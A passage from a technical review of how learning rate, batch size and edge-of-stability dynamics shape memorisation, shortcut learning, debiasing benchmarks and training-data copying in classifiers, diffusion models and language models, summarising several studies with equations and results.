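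### Estimating memorisation from the sweeps

Barsbey and colleagues didn't measure memorisation scores, but the gap between training and test accuracy on exceptions gives a rough estimate of the exceptions' average score. Training accuracy was 100% in these runs, so only the test accuracy on exceptions is missing.

On Double MNIST, the two digits match by chance in about 10% of test images. If ResNet-50 classified all of those correctly, its overall accuracy of 42.0% at the worst learning rate means it classified about 36% of the other images correctly. This gives the exceptions in the training set an average memorisation score of about 0.64. The same calculation gives about 0.05 at the best learning rate.

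A better learning rate probably reduced memorisation of exceptions by a lot. The memorisation scores fell because the network could classify exceptions it hadn't seen. It still fitted the exceptions in its training set, since every run continued until the network fitted all of its training examples. The sweeps therefore can't show whether a large rate makes a rare example harder to store.

These sweeps also can't show what happens to examples that a network can fit only by memorising them. In the setting that Barsbey and colleagues study, the core feature always gives the correct label, so a network can use it to classify every exception, as with the duck on the forest floor. The data include no deliberate equivalent of the puffin seen from below or the mislabelled woodpecker. If a network confidently classifies a woodpecker as a landbird but its label is "waterbird", the prediction counts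 as a confident error, so implicit reweighting would increase the influence of that wrong label too. Whether large learning rates still help when labels are noisy is a separate question.

### Full batches, mini-batches and evolutionary game theory

If small batches have the same effect as a large learning rate, gradient noise may partly explain both. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that mini-batch noise favours the core feature, while full-batch training favours the spurious one, which they call a shortcut. They vary the batch size but not the learning rate.

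Their model treats training examples as players in a game. Each example contains one core feature and one shortcut, and the network has a separate group of neurons for each. An example follows the core strategy if its gradient mainly trains the core neurons, and the shortcut strategy if its gradient mainly trains the shortcut neurons. Its payoff is the drop in its squared-error loss after an update. More examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff in the next round, and occasionally an example switches at random.

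Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how much training the core and shortcut neurons have already had, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measure how much each strategy affects the other group of neurons. With $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the formulas give these payoffs:

| | Update trains core neurons | Update trains shortcut neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shortcut strategy | 0.3 | 0.6 |

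Each strategy works best when all examples share it. The core strategy then gives the larger benefit, but it is riskier because it fails when the update trains the shortcut neurons.

In full-batch training, every example's payoff depends on the whole dataset. With these numbers, the core strategy has the higher payoff only when more than 57% of the examples follow it. Out of 100 examples, 43 would have to switch at random in one round for the game to leave the state where all follow the core strategy, and 58 for it to leave the state where all follow the shortcut. As random switches become rarer, the game therefore spends almost all its time in the shortcut state. Li, Gai and Zhang prove this for a range of values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\gamma$.

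With mini-batches, an example's payoff depends on the other examples in its batch. Suppose the batch size is 10 and almost every example follows the shortcut strategy. If ten core followers happen to share a batch, each receives 1.2, while the shortcut followers in other batches receive 0.6. The core strategy then gains followers. Ten shortcut followers who share a batch in a population of core followers receive 0.6 each and gain no advantage. In a large enough dataset, the core strategy therefore wins in the long run.

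The theorem assumes that the core strategy yields a larger gain than the shortcut strategy when all examples follow it. This holds in the example because the shortcut neurons have had more training, which leaves less to gain from training them further. The theorem therefore shows that mini-batches help training find the strategy with the larger gain, which is the core strategy by assumption. Li, Gai and Zhang acknowledge that the core strategy's advantage can shrink as the network fits noise, and that recovery may be very difficult once the network has learned the shortcut thoroughly.

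Mini-batches alone don't guarantee a good outcome, since the network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem trains on them and still relies on the spurious feature. But the theorem requires very large batches, so the gradients contain little noise. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on the amount of noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar also found preliminary evidence that a network can split into separate core and spurious parts, as the game assumes.

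Li, Gai and Zhang tested their account on a version of Colored MNIST with two classes, digits 0–4 and digits 5–9. Colour matched the label in 90% of the images. A fully connected network reached 100% training accuracy with either full batches or batches of 128. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients clustered mainly by colour, and after mini-batch training they clustered by class. The network also relied less on colour at smaller batch sizes.

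Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with mini-batches, but colour matched the label in 90% of the test images, so a network that used only colour would have scored about 90%. If all the errors fell on the 10% of images where colour was misleading, accuracy on those images was about 71% with full batches and 81% with mini-batches, though the real difference could be smaller.

They also checked whether different neurons handle the two features. They froze the network and retrained its last layer twice with an L1 penalty, once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour. Predicting the digit class used three of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, and predicting the colour used one other neuron. The penalty favours solutions with few neurons, so this shows that a few neurons are enough for each feature, but other neurons might also carry information about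 both.

In the confident-error account, confident errors matter because cross-entropy makes bias-aligned examples contribute almost nothing, whereas the game uses squared error and depends on which examples share a batch. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, and Barsbey and colleagues' batch-size sweep fits either.

### How much tuning explains in debiasing benchmarks

Barsbey and colleagues recommend comparing every new debiasing method with ordinary training at a large learning rate. Studies that tuned these methods carefully provide more independent evidence on how much the learning rate matters.

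*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and other settings for each method. After tuning, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), which introduced the AFR method, lists 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training. Without tuning, AFR scored between 72.3% and 84.4% on Waterbirds and 61.0% and 81.1% on CelebA, depending on one setting. Much of AFR's apparent advantage therefore depends on how well the ordinary network was tuned.

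The same is true of Just Train Twice, a method that trains one network briefly and then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first misclassified many times over. Idrissi and colleagues measured an average over four datasets of 74.1% for this method and 73.5% for ordinary training. Methods that use group labels during training kept a clearer lead, and GroupDRO averaged 80.5%.

The learning rate mattered more than any other setting, but the largest rate was not always the best. Idrissi and colleagues tried 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. On all four datasets, ordinary training did best at 0.0001, while reweighting the groups so that each appeared equally often did best at 0.00001.

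This doesn't directly contradict Barsbey and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks and could choose when to stop. A small learning rate moves the weights less, so it keeps the network close to its pretrained state if training stops early. That may limit memorisation, particularly when reweighting repeatedly shows the network the same few exceptions. On CelebA, the best run with reweighted groups stopped after about six epochs. Barsbey and colleagues instead trained until the network fitted all the training data, which removes this advantage of small rates.

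Other benchmarks give mixed results. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) tested the same three rates with three levels of weight decay. On Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with several spurious features, the largest rate and the weakest decay worked best for every method. Small rates with strong decay, which were the usual settings for GroupDRO and for giving rare groups more weight, didn't help on this dataset.

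*Rank2Replace* (2026) shows that weight decay can reverse the effect of the learning rate. Without weight decay, raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 improved GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.3%. With a weight decay of 0.1, the same change lowered it from 58.2% to 49.3%. The paper's own method was much less sensitive to the rate. Without weight decay, its worst-group accuracy changed by less than one point across a hundredfold range of rates.

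Unequal tuning can distort comparisons between methods. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) tried several pairs of learning rate and weight decay for GroupDRO, but for ordinary training it tuned only the learning rate, and only on text datasets. This difference could explain part of any performance gap between the two methods.

Finding a good rate also requires validation data with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, ordinary training lost 15.6 points of worst-group accuracy and Just Train Twice lost 19.7. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports a similar drop on Waterbirds and CelebA. An engineer who doesn't know which groups exist can't choose the rate by worst-group accuracy. Picking the largest rate that trains stably would not require group labels, but the largest rate Idrissi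 and colleagues tried was not the best one for ordinary training on any of their four datasets.

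## Cutting the learning rate in mid-training: which examples gain and which lose

The learning-rate sweeps compared the final accuracy of whole training runs, using data with no planted atypical or mislabelled images. Kwag and colleagues planted both kinds and tracked how a single cut in the learning rate affected each. At the higher rate, the network fitted both kinds faster and ordinary images more slowly. This is evidence against the idea that a large learning rate generally discourages a network from fitting rare examples.

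### One run split in two

The network had two hidden layers and learned to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, by full-batch gradient descent on squared error. Kwag and colleagues tracked four groups of 50 images:

- Inliers are images close to the average image of their class.
- Boundary points are ordinary images whose 50 nearest neighbours include about as many cars as trucks.
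- Atypical inputs are correctly labelled images with their pixel values shifted away from the other class, by three times the difference between the two class averages.
- Mislabelled points are typical images with the wrong label.

Training began at a learning rate of 0.01, so it reached the edge of stability when the sharpness rose to 2/0.01 = 200. Kwag and colleagues then split the run into two branches. One continued at 0.01 and stayed at the edge, while the other continued at 0.005, which raised the limit to 400 and let the sharpness climb again. The branches had the same data, initial weights and training up to the split, and full-batch gradient descent is deterministic, so any later difference between them comes from the cut in learning rate.

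For the same gradient, a step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights twice as far as a step at 0.005, so after equal numbers of steps the 0.005 branch would look slower on every example. Kwag and colleagues therefore compared the branches at equal distance travelled (learning rate times number of steps), for example after 1,000 steps at 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.005.

At equal distance, the branch with a learning rate of 0.01 had a lower median loss over five initialisations on the atypical inputs and mislabelled points, while the branch at 0.005 had a lower median loss on the inliers and boundary points. The difference was largest when the cut came just as training reached the edge, and it faded when the cut came much later.

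### How training corrects itself at the edge

The explanation starts from a theory of why training at the edge of stability doesn't diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, follow two quantities. One is the displacement $x$ of the weights along the steepest direction, and the other is the amount $y$ by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Each step changes them roughly as follows:

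$$x \to -(1 + \eta y)\,x, \qquad\qquad y \to y + \eta\left(a - \frac{b\,x^2}{2}\right).$$

The constant $a$ measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and $b$ measures how quickly the sharpness varies as the weights move.

While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises by about $\eta a$ per step. Once it passes $2/\eta$, the weights swing from side to side, farther with each step. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, for example, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.1. When the swings exceed $\sqrt{2a/b}$, the second formula turns negative and the sharpness falls. Once it drops below $2/\eta$, the swings die down and the cycle starts again, much like a series of small catapults.

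The correction is possible because the curvature of the loss varies with the weights. As the weights swing across the valley, the gradients on the two sides don't quite cancel, and the remainder pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Damian and colleagues show that training then behaves, on average, as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$.

Averaged over the swings, the weights move in the direction

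$$-\nabla L - \frac{a}{b}\,\nabla S, \qquad a = -\nabla L \cdot \nabla S, \qquad b = \|\nabla S\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $S$ is the sharpness. The first term is ordinary gradient descent, and the second keeps the sharpness down. The halved branch does without the second term until it reaches its new limit. Kwag and colleagues use this to work out what happens to the loss $\ell_k$ of one group of examples. A short distance $\tau$ after the split,

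$$\ell_k^{\text{halved}} - \ell_k^{\text{edge}} \approx \frac{a}{b}\,\big(\nabla \ell_k \cdot \nabla S\big)\,\tau .$$

A group gains from the higher rate if the movements that lower the sharpness also lower the group's loss. For the training set as a whole, $\nabla L \cdot \nabla S = -a$, which is negative while training is pushing the sharpness up, so movements that lower the sharpness raise the average loss. At equal distance, staying at the edge therefore slows progress on the average example, and if some groups gain, others lose. At equal numbers of steps, the higher rate could still give a lower loss on every group, because it covers twice the distance.

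### A gradient along the steepest direction

The product $\nabla \ell_k \cdot \nabla S$ is awkward to compute, so Kwag and colleagues mostly used a simpler measure. It is the part of a group's gradient that lies along the steepest direction $v$:

$$(\nabla \ell_k \cdot v)^2 = \|\nabla \ell_k\|^2 \cos^2\theta_k .$$

This splits into the size of the gradient and its alignment with $v$, $\cos^2\theta_k$, which is 1 if the gradient points along $v$ and 0 if it is perpendicular. A group needs a gradient that is well aligned and stays large. The table gives the median alignment soon after training reached the edge.

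| Group | Alignment with the steepest direction | Learning rate that fitted it faster |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical inputs | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Mislabelled points | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Boundary points | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Inliers | 0.02 | 0.005 |

To test whether alignment matters, Kwag and colleagues changed how they made the atypical inputs. Originally, they shifted every image parallel to the line joining the two class averages. In the control, they shifted each image about as far but in its own random direction. The median distance from the class average was 69.4 in one version and 70.3 in the other. With this change, the part of the group's gradient along the steepest direction shrank by a factor of about ten, and the trade-off between the groups largely disappeared.

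The averaging explains why. If 50 images pull the weights in the same direction, their average pull is as strong as each one's. If they pull in 50 random directions, the average is only about a seventh as strong, and little of it points in any one of those directions. So an unusual image gains from the higher rate only if other images are unusual in the same way.

The theory doesn't strictly justify using the steepest direction, $v$, as a stand-in for the sharpness gradient, $\nabla S$. The weights swing back and forth along $v$, but their lasting movement is towards lower sharpness, a mostly different direction. The median alignment between $v$ and $\nabla S$ was only 0.05. Kwag and colleagues therefore also computed $\nabla \ell_k \cdot \nabla S$ directly. The two measures ranked the groups similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81, and agreed on the top group at 77% of the checkpoints.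 The stand-in worked well for the atypical and mislabelled groups and worst for the inliers.

### A gradient that persists

In the second control, Kwag and colleagues kept the data and initial weights but replaced squared error with cross-entropy, under which confidently classified images have almost no gradient. The gradient of the atypical inputs still pointed along the steepest direction, but its component in that direction shrank by orders of magnitude, and these inputs no longer gained from the higher rate.

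The mislabelled points became the only group that did. A typical car labelled "truck" resembles many correctly labelled cars, so the network keeps predicting "car" and the example's gradient stays large.

The cross-entropy result matters more in practice because most classifiers train with that loss. It is also less welcome, because the higher rate sped up the fitting of wrong labels but not of unusual images with correct labels. This is consistent with the concern from the sweeps that confident errors would give more weight to wrong labels as well.

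### Fitting a rare example and storing it

The researchers shifted all 50 atypical inputs in this experiment parallel to the same line, cars one way and trucks the other, so a network can learn a single feature that serves the whole group. This makes them different from one-off examples like the puffin seen from below. If one were missing from the training set, the network could still learn its label from the other 49, so its memorisation score would probably be low. The images shifted in random directions are closer to one-offs, and the higher learning rate gave them no clear advantage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that large learning rates encourage a network to store isolated examples.

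The mislabelled points are a more serious problem for the claim that large learning rates discourage memorisation. No shared feature separates a mislabelled car from correctly labelled ones, so the network can hardly fit the wrong label without storing something about that particular image. The network fitted these labels faster at the higher rate with both loss functions.

In earlier experiments by You and colleagues, by contrast, a large initial rate helped a network resist noisy examples. They used mini-batches, whose noise can disrupt what a network has stored. Kwag and colleagues repeated their experiment with batches of 128, and the atypical inputs again gained most from the higher rate, but batches that large also produce relatively little noise. They also measured how fast the loss falls after the split rather than what the network has stored by the end.

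### More networks, more classes and natural images

The group that gains depends on the network. In a convolutional network, both the atypical inputs and the mislabelled points gained from the higher rate. In a ResNet, the mislabelled points gained most. These networks transform an image before classifying it, so images that are far apart in pixel values don't necessarily have unusual gradients.

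The trade-off also weakens as the number of classes grows. Kwag and colleagues ran the experiment on small versions of ImageNet photographs. With two or three classes, only the atypical inputs did better at the higher rate, while every other group, including the mislabelled points, did better after the cut. With five or ten classes, every group did better after the cut. More classes bring more steep directions, so no single group dominates the steepest one. With ten classes, the mislabelled points accounted for about 25% of the gradient's size but only 3% of the alignment. Most real classifiers have many classes, so it is doubtful that the two-class result carries over to them.

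Planted outliers may also behave differently from natural ones. Kwag and colleagues therefore measured, for all 10,000 car and truck images, how far each lay from its class average and how closely its gradient followed the steepest direction. The rank correlation was −0.11 before training reached the edge and 0.39 at the edge, where the gradients of more unusual images had a moderate tendency to follow the steepest direction more closely. Later in training, the correlation turned negative. The correlation at the edge supports the first link in the explanation, between unusual images and the steepest direction, but it doesn't show that natural outliers went on to gain from the higher rate.

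### Pairs of groups that pull in opposite directions

Outliers may also make the loss so steep. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. At chosen steps, they picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. These images formed pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. In one pair, the first group showed planes against a bright blue sky, and the second showed other things, such as birds, against the same kind of sky.

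A new network has no features that distinguish a bird from a plane, but it does respond to a large area of blue. Its quickest way to lower the loss is to predict "plane" for sky images about as often as that is right. The planes and the other sky images then pull the weights in opposite directions, and the two pulls roughly cancel. As training continues, the network amplifies its internal signals, including its response to the sky. A small change in the weights can then shift the predictions on all sky images at once, and the loss becomes steep in the direction of that change because the shift helps one group and badly hurts the other.

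Rosenfeld and Risteski show this in a two-layer linear model with output $c\,(b x + b' z)$, where $x$ is a useful feature and $z$ is a feature for which two groups of outliers pull $b'$ in opposite directions. The best value of $b'$ is zero. But the curvature in the direction of $b'$ is $c^2$ times the average of $z^2$, and training raises $c$ to make better use of $x$. If $c$ doubles, this curvature quadruples, even if $b'$ stays at zero.

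Once the sharpness passes the limit, one step makes the network predict "plane" more strongly for every sky image, and the next step reverses the change. After each step, the sky images whose predictions got worse have the larger loss and, under cross-entropy, the larger gradient. That gradient pushes the network to rely less on the sky. To check this, Rosenfeld and Risteski showed the network a plain block of sky colour during training and measured how strongly it responded. The response grew quickly at first, then slowly declined once the oscillation began. When they trained another network, a VGG-11, at a very small learning rate, its response to such features kept growing.

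This supports the claim that large learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features through oscillation, and without mini-batch noise. But Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the images into groups by eye and don't define exactly what an opposing signal is. They also point out that methods that reduce oscillation sometimes improve test accuracy, so oscillation can't always help.

The two experiments are compatible. In both, training at the edge responds strongly to groups of unusual examples with persistent errors. Errors on a bird against the sky can improve the network's rule, because the bird has a core feature that the network can learn. The network is likely to memorise the label of a mislabelled car, since no such feature supports that label.

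### Noise that a stable network can't fit

These experiments measure how fast a network fits different examples. A separate group of theorems describes which functions a network can settle on, given that its sharpness must stay at or below $2/\eta$, but not how training reaches them.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, study the simplest case, with one input number $x$, one hidden layer and squared error. Each hidden neuron is off on one side of some point and responds in a straight line on the other. The network's output $f(x)$ is therefore a chain of straight pieces joined at kinks. If the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, then

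$$\int |f''(x)|\, g(x)\, dx \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{1}{2} + x_{\max}\sqrt{2L} .$$

The left-hand side adds up the sizes of all the kinks, each weighted by $g(x)$, which is largest in the middle of the data and close to zero at the ends. On the right, $x_{\max}$ is the largest input size and $L$ is the training loss. If a network fits every label exactly, $L$ is zero, so the weighted total is at most 2 at a learning rate of 0.4 and at most 99.5 at a rate of 0.01.

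To fit $n$ evenly spaced points whose labels are pure noise, a function has to bend at nearly every point. The points get closer together as $n$ grows, so each bend gets sharper in proportion to $n$, and the total change in slope grows like $n^2$. Qiao and colleagues prove that a stable network, however many neurons it has, can't fit all the noisy labels unless the learning rate is at most about $1/n^2$, so ten times as much data lowers that limit by a factor of about a hundred.

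Another experiment used a network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function. At a learning rate of 0.4 the network learned a simple function with few kinks, and at much lower rates it began to fit the noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate rate, because a very large rate leaves too few kinks to follow the true function.

This is the clearest proof that a large learning rate can prevent memorisation, but the limit applies to real patterns as well as noise. A real narrow bump, the one-dimensional counterpart of an atypical example, counts as much towards the limit as a wrong label of the same size and shape. The theorem also rules out fitting every noisy label, but the network could still fit a few, especially near the ends of the data.

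*The Road Taken* (2026) reports that in real training, even plain gradient descent can settle above the $2/\eta$ limit, by a factor of up to about 1.6 as the learning rate grows. This matters little for the one-dimensional theorems, because Qiao and colleagues allow for such an excess by using a correspondingly smaller learning rate in the formulas.

### Why the protection weakens in many dimensions

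Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extend the analysis to $d$-dimensional inputs spread evenly through a ball. They find that a stable network still generalises with enough data, but the amount it needs grows exponentially with $d$.

The limit on sharpness only weakly constrains neurons that respond to few examples, because sharpness is an average over the training set. Each neuron's contribution is scaled in part by the square of the share of examples that activate it. This factor alone makes the contribution at least 2,500 times smaller for a neuron that responds to 1% of the data than for one that responds to half of it. The rarely active neuron can therefore have large weights and strongly bend the output for the few examples it covers while sharpness stays low.

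With one input number, such neurons fit only at the two ends of the data. A ball in many dimensions has very many separate directions, and a flat cut near the surface in any of them can isolate a few examples. Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering, because the neurons break the dataset into small pieces. They prove that, in the worst case, the gap between training and test error shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of input numbers. Halving this bound takes 45 times as much data with ten input numbers and about 47 million times as much with 50. For networks whose weights stay small, the guaranteed upper bound on the gap shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

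One experiment used a wide network trained on 512 noisy examples with ten input numbers each. At a learning rate of 0.9, training reached the edge of stability, and each neuron responded to at most about 10% of the examples. The network's squared error against the true function, measured at the training inputs, was 1.105. The label noise had a variance of 1, so the network had fitted nearly all of it, which shows that a network can memorise noise at a large learning rate and at the edge of stability. With weight decay and a rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055, but because two settings changed at once, this doesn't show that the smaller rate helped.

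### How the shape of the data decides

Real images contain thousands of numbers, yet networks often generalise well from them. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, attribute this to the shape of the data. The limit on sharpness works well only when small groups of examples are hard to separate from the rest.

The extreme case is data on the surface of a sphere. A flat cut can separate any point there from all the others, so a network can give each example a neuron of its own. Liang and colleagues prove that such a network can fit any labels at all with a sharpness of at most

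$$1 + \frac{D^2 + 2}{n},$$

where $D$ is the largest size of a label. With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, this is 1.003, so the network is stable at any learning rate up to about 1.99. These neurons are example-specific features in the plainest sense, and the cap on sharpness does nothing to prevent them.

At the other extreme, the examples lie along a few straight lines in a space with many dimensions. Each neuron's cut crosses a line at a single point, and the neuron responds to everything on one side of that point. It can't respond to only one example in the middle of a line, so each line behaves much like the one-dimensional case. More generally, for data on a few flat pieces with $m$ dimensions each, the guarantee depends on $m$ and hardly at all on the number of dimensions in the surrounding space.

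Liang and colleagues trained a network on data from a sphere and on data from 20 lines, with 50 numbers per input, noisy labels and the same training procedure. The network's error against the true function was 1.02 on the sphere, about equal to the variance of the noise, and 0.07 on the lines. They also compared handwritten digits with random inputs, using the same true function to produce the labels. The network soon fitted the noise on the random inputs, but on the digits it did not do so for tens of thousands of steps.

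Even among the digits, protection was uneven. For each image, the researchers measured the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through the image left on one side. The network made larger errors on images where this share was small, which were those on the outskirts of the dataset. A large learning rate may therefore restrain a network least on its most isolated examples. If the puffin seen from below lies on the outskirts and the mislabelled woodpecker lies among other woodpeckers, the cap on sharpness would make the woodpecker's wrong label harder to store than the puffin's label, which is the desired result.

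The experiment on cars and trucks is a reason not to rely on this, because the mislabelled images were typical of their class and the network still fitted them faster at the higher learning rate. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can probably separate even a fairly typical image from the rest. The theorems also cover only networks with one hidden layer, and deeper networks can rearrange the data before classifying it.

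Kwag and colleagues looked for shattering in a small network with 50 hidden neurons and 208 training points, eight of which they had pushed in the same direction. One neuron came to respond to seven of the eight and another to six, and both responded to almost none of the other points. These neurons responded to the group rather than storing individual points. They had formed before training reached the edge of stability, so the instability didn't create them.

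### Do flat minima generalise better?

A common argument for large learning rates is that they lead to flatter minima, and that flatter minima generalise better. The first claim is fairly secure for gradient descent, since training can't settle where the sharpness is far above $2/\eta$. Researchers disagree about the second.

One objection is that sharpness can change while the network's predictions stay the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sharpness but none of the outputs. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) credits this argument to Dinh and colleagues in 2017. The objection doesn't undermine the theorem about one-dimensional data, under which low sharpness rules out a complicated function but high sharpness doesn't imply one.

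Other researchers have looked for measures of flatness that such rescaling can't change. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) acknowledges that ordinary sharpness predicts generalisation poorly in many recent studies, proposes a replacement, and reports that the replacement correlates strongly with generalisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues also describe work on grokking in which Han and colleagues prevented one rescaling-invariant measure from falling during training, which kept the network from getting past the memorisation stage.

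Mason-Williams and colleagues found contrary evidence when they trained several kinds of image network with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation. Networks trained with these methods generalised better and often ended in sharper minima, by measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights. Among networks trained with none of the methods, however, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test performance. In a separate test on artificial data, moving two classes closer together made the minimum sharper even when the network classified every new example correctly.

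A network may thus need sharp bends to draw a fine but correct distinction, so a cap on sharpness could discourage it from learning rare but correct exceptions as well as from memorising errors. But Mason-Williams and colleagues did not measure the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so their results don't directly test the cap that the learning rate imposes.

Kwag and colleagues suggest that studies disagree because the benefit of limited sharpness depends on which examples dominate the steepest direction. They tried to change which examples dominated, using photographs of cats and dogs. When they shifted the atypical inputs by three times the difference between the class averages, the boundary points lay farthest from their class averages, dominated the steepest direction and gained most from the higher rate. The branch at the higher rate also coped better with adversarial changes to test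 images near the boundary. When they increased the shift to ten times the difference, the atypical inputs dominated the steepest direction instead. The branch at the higher rate then did worse on the adversarial test but better on new images far from the rest of the data. Each comparison used a single initialisation, and the adversarial test used only 50 images, so the reversal could be due to chance.

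## Image generators and language models: when a larger learning rate memorises less and when it memorises more

The networks discussed so far predict a label or a number. Image generators and language models produce whole images and passages of text, so they can reproduce a training example outright, sometimes including someone's private details. A larger learning rate made small image generators copy less, but made language models memorise more of the private records in their training data. The two results are partly compatible, because the studies define memorisation differently and stop training at different points.

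### How to measure memorisation in a generator

The simplest measure of memorisation is the share of generated items that match a training item. Researchers look for exact matches in strings of symbols and near matches in photographs. To test verbatim recall in language models, they often give the model the start of a training text and check whether it reproduces the rest. For private details such as phone numbers, they compare the probability the model gives the true value with the probability it gives decoys or details from documents outside the training set.

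These measures differ from the memorisation score, which compares networks trained with and without an example. A generator may often reproduce an image that appears 100 times in its training set, even though each copy has a memorisation score near zero. A language model may complete a common phrase correctly without having trained on a particular document that contains it.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a measure that is closer to the memorisation score. They split a set of records into two random halves and train one model on each. For a private detail in the first half, they calculate

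$$\text{TRA} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \big[\log p(x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\big].$$

The detail consists of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The model trained on the first half gives token $x_t$ a probability of $p(x_t)$ based on the text before it, and the reference model, trained on the other half, gives it $p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$. If the first model gives each token of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives each one 0.05, the TRA is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The average TRA over many random splits equals a version of Feldman's score that uses log-probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, and a single pair of models gives a noisier estimate of it.

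### Why a perfectly trained diffusion model copies

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Each training step adds random noise to a training image and adjusts the network to get better at recovering the original. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

Suppose each training example $x_i$ is a single number. Its noisy version is $y = \mu x_i + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets the noise level, and $\mu$ is close to 1 when the noise is weak. The estimate of the original that minimises the training loss is a weighted average of the training examples:

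$$\hat{x}(y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-(y-\mu x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-(y-\mu x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The examples closest to $y$ get most of the weight. If the training set contains only −1 and 1, and $\mu = 1$, the formula simplifies to $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, a noisy value of 0.02 gives an estimate of 0.02, about halfway between the two examples. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the same value gives 0.96. As the noise level falls, the model therefore moves almost every starting point to one of the two training examples. A network that minimised the training loss exactly would generate only those examples.

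### A learning rate too large to settle on copying

Real diffusion models copy some of their training images, but far fewer than this calculation suggests. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) argues that the learning rate is part of the reason.

The network outputs the score, $(\mu\hat{x}(y) - y)/\sigma^2$, which gives the direction in which to move a noisy input. This score is unrelated to the memorisation score. In the example above with $\sigma = 0.1$, it has a slope of about −100 at each training example and 9,900 halfway between them. A network that copies its training set must therefore learn a function whose slope changes sharply between neighbouring examples, and the changes get sharper as the noise gets weaker.

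As in Qiao and colleagues' theorem about noisy labels, the learning rate $\eta$ limits how much the function of a settled two-layer network can bend, here to a weighted total of about $1/(2\eta)$ plus terms that shrink with the loss. A network close to the exact minimiser needs a total of at least a constant times $1/\sigma^2$. When the noise is weak enough, the network therefore can't settle arbitrarily close to the minimiser if

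$$\eta > \frac{4096\,\sigma^2}{\mu\, n^2 \Delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two of them. Noise ten times weaker lowers this limit by a factor of about a hundred. Mini-batch noise plays no part in the argument, which also works for full gradient descent.

The theorem rules out perfect copying but not near-perfect copying. It guarantees a gap between the network's loss and the lowest possible loss, but the size of that gap depends on how large the network's output weights may be. With the limit on weights that Wu and colleagues suggest, the guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^{20}$, and at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.1$ that factor is $10^{-20}$, so the experiments are better evidence that the effect matters.

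In one experiment, a small diffusion model was trained on ten points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. At a learning rate of 0.05, the model generated points close to those ten, while at a rate of 2 its points spread out much like the original distribution. The number of epochs was inversely proportional to the rate, so the low-rate model made 40 times as many passes through the data. In a related experiment with 20 one-dimensional points, networks trained at larger rates stayed further from the exact minimiser.

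However, the large learning rate is well suited to Gaussian data. At that rate the network can learn only a nearly linear score, and a linear score generates a Gaussian distribution. If the training points had formed two clusters, the same restriction could have made the model fill the space between them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee better generated data at larger rates.

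### Timing rule learning and copying separately

Less copying is an improvement only if the model still learns what its training data have in common. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) tested for both copying and learning by training generators on tiny images that obey a known rule. Each image has 36 black or white pixels divided into groups of equal size, and every group must contain an even number of black pixels.

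In each run, the rule time is the first step at which more than 90% of generated images reliably obey the rule. The memorisation time is the first step at which more than 10% are reliably exact copies of training images. Between these two steps, the model mostly produces images that are both correct and new.

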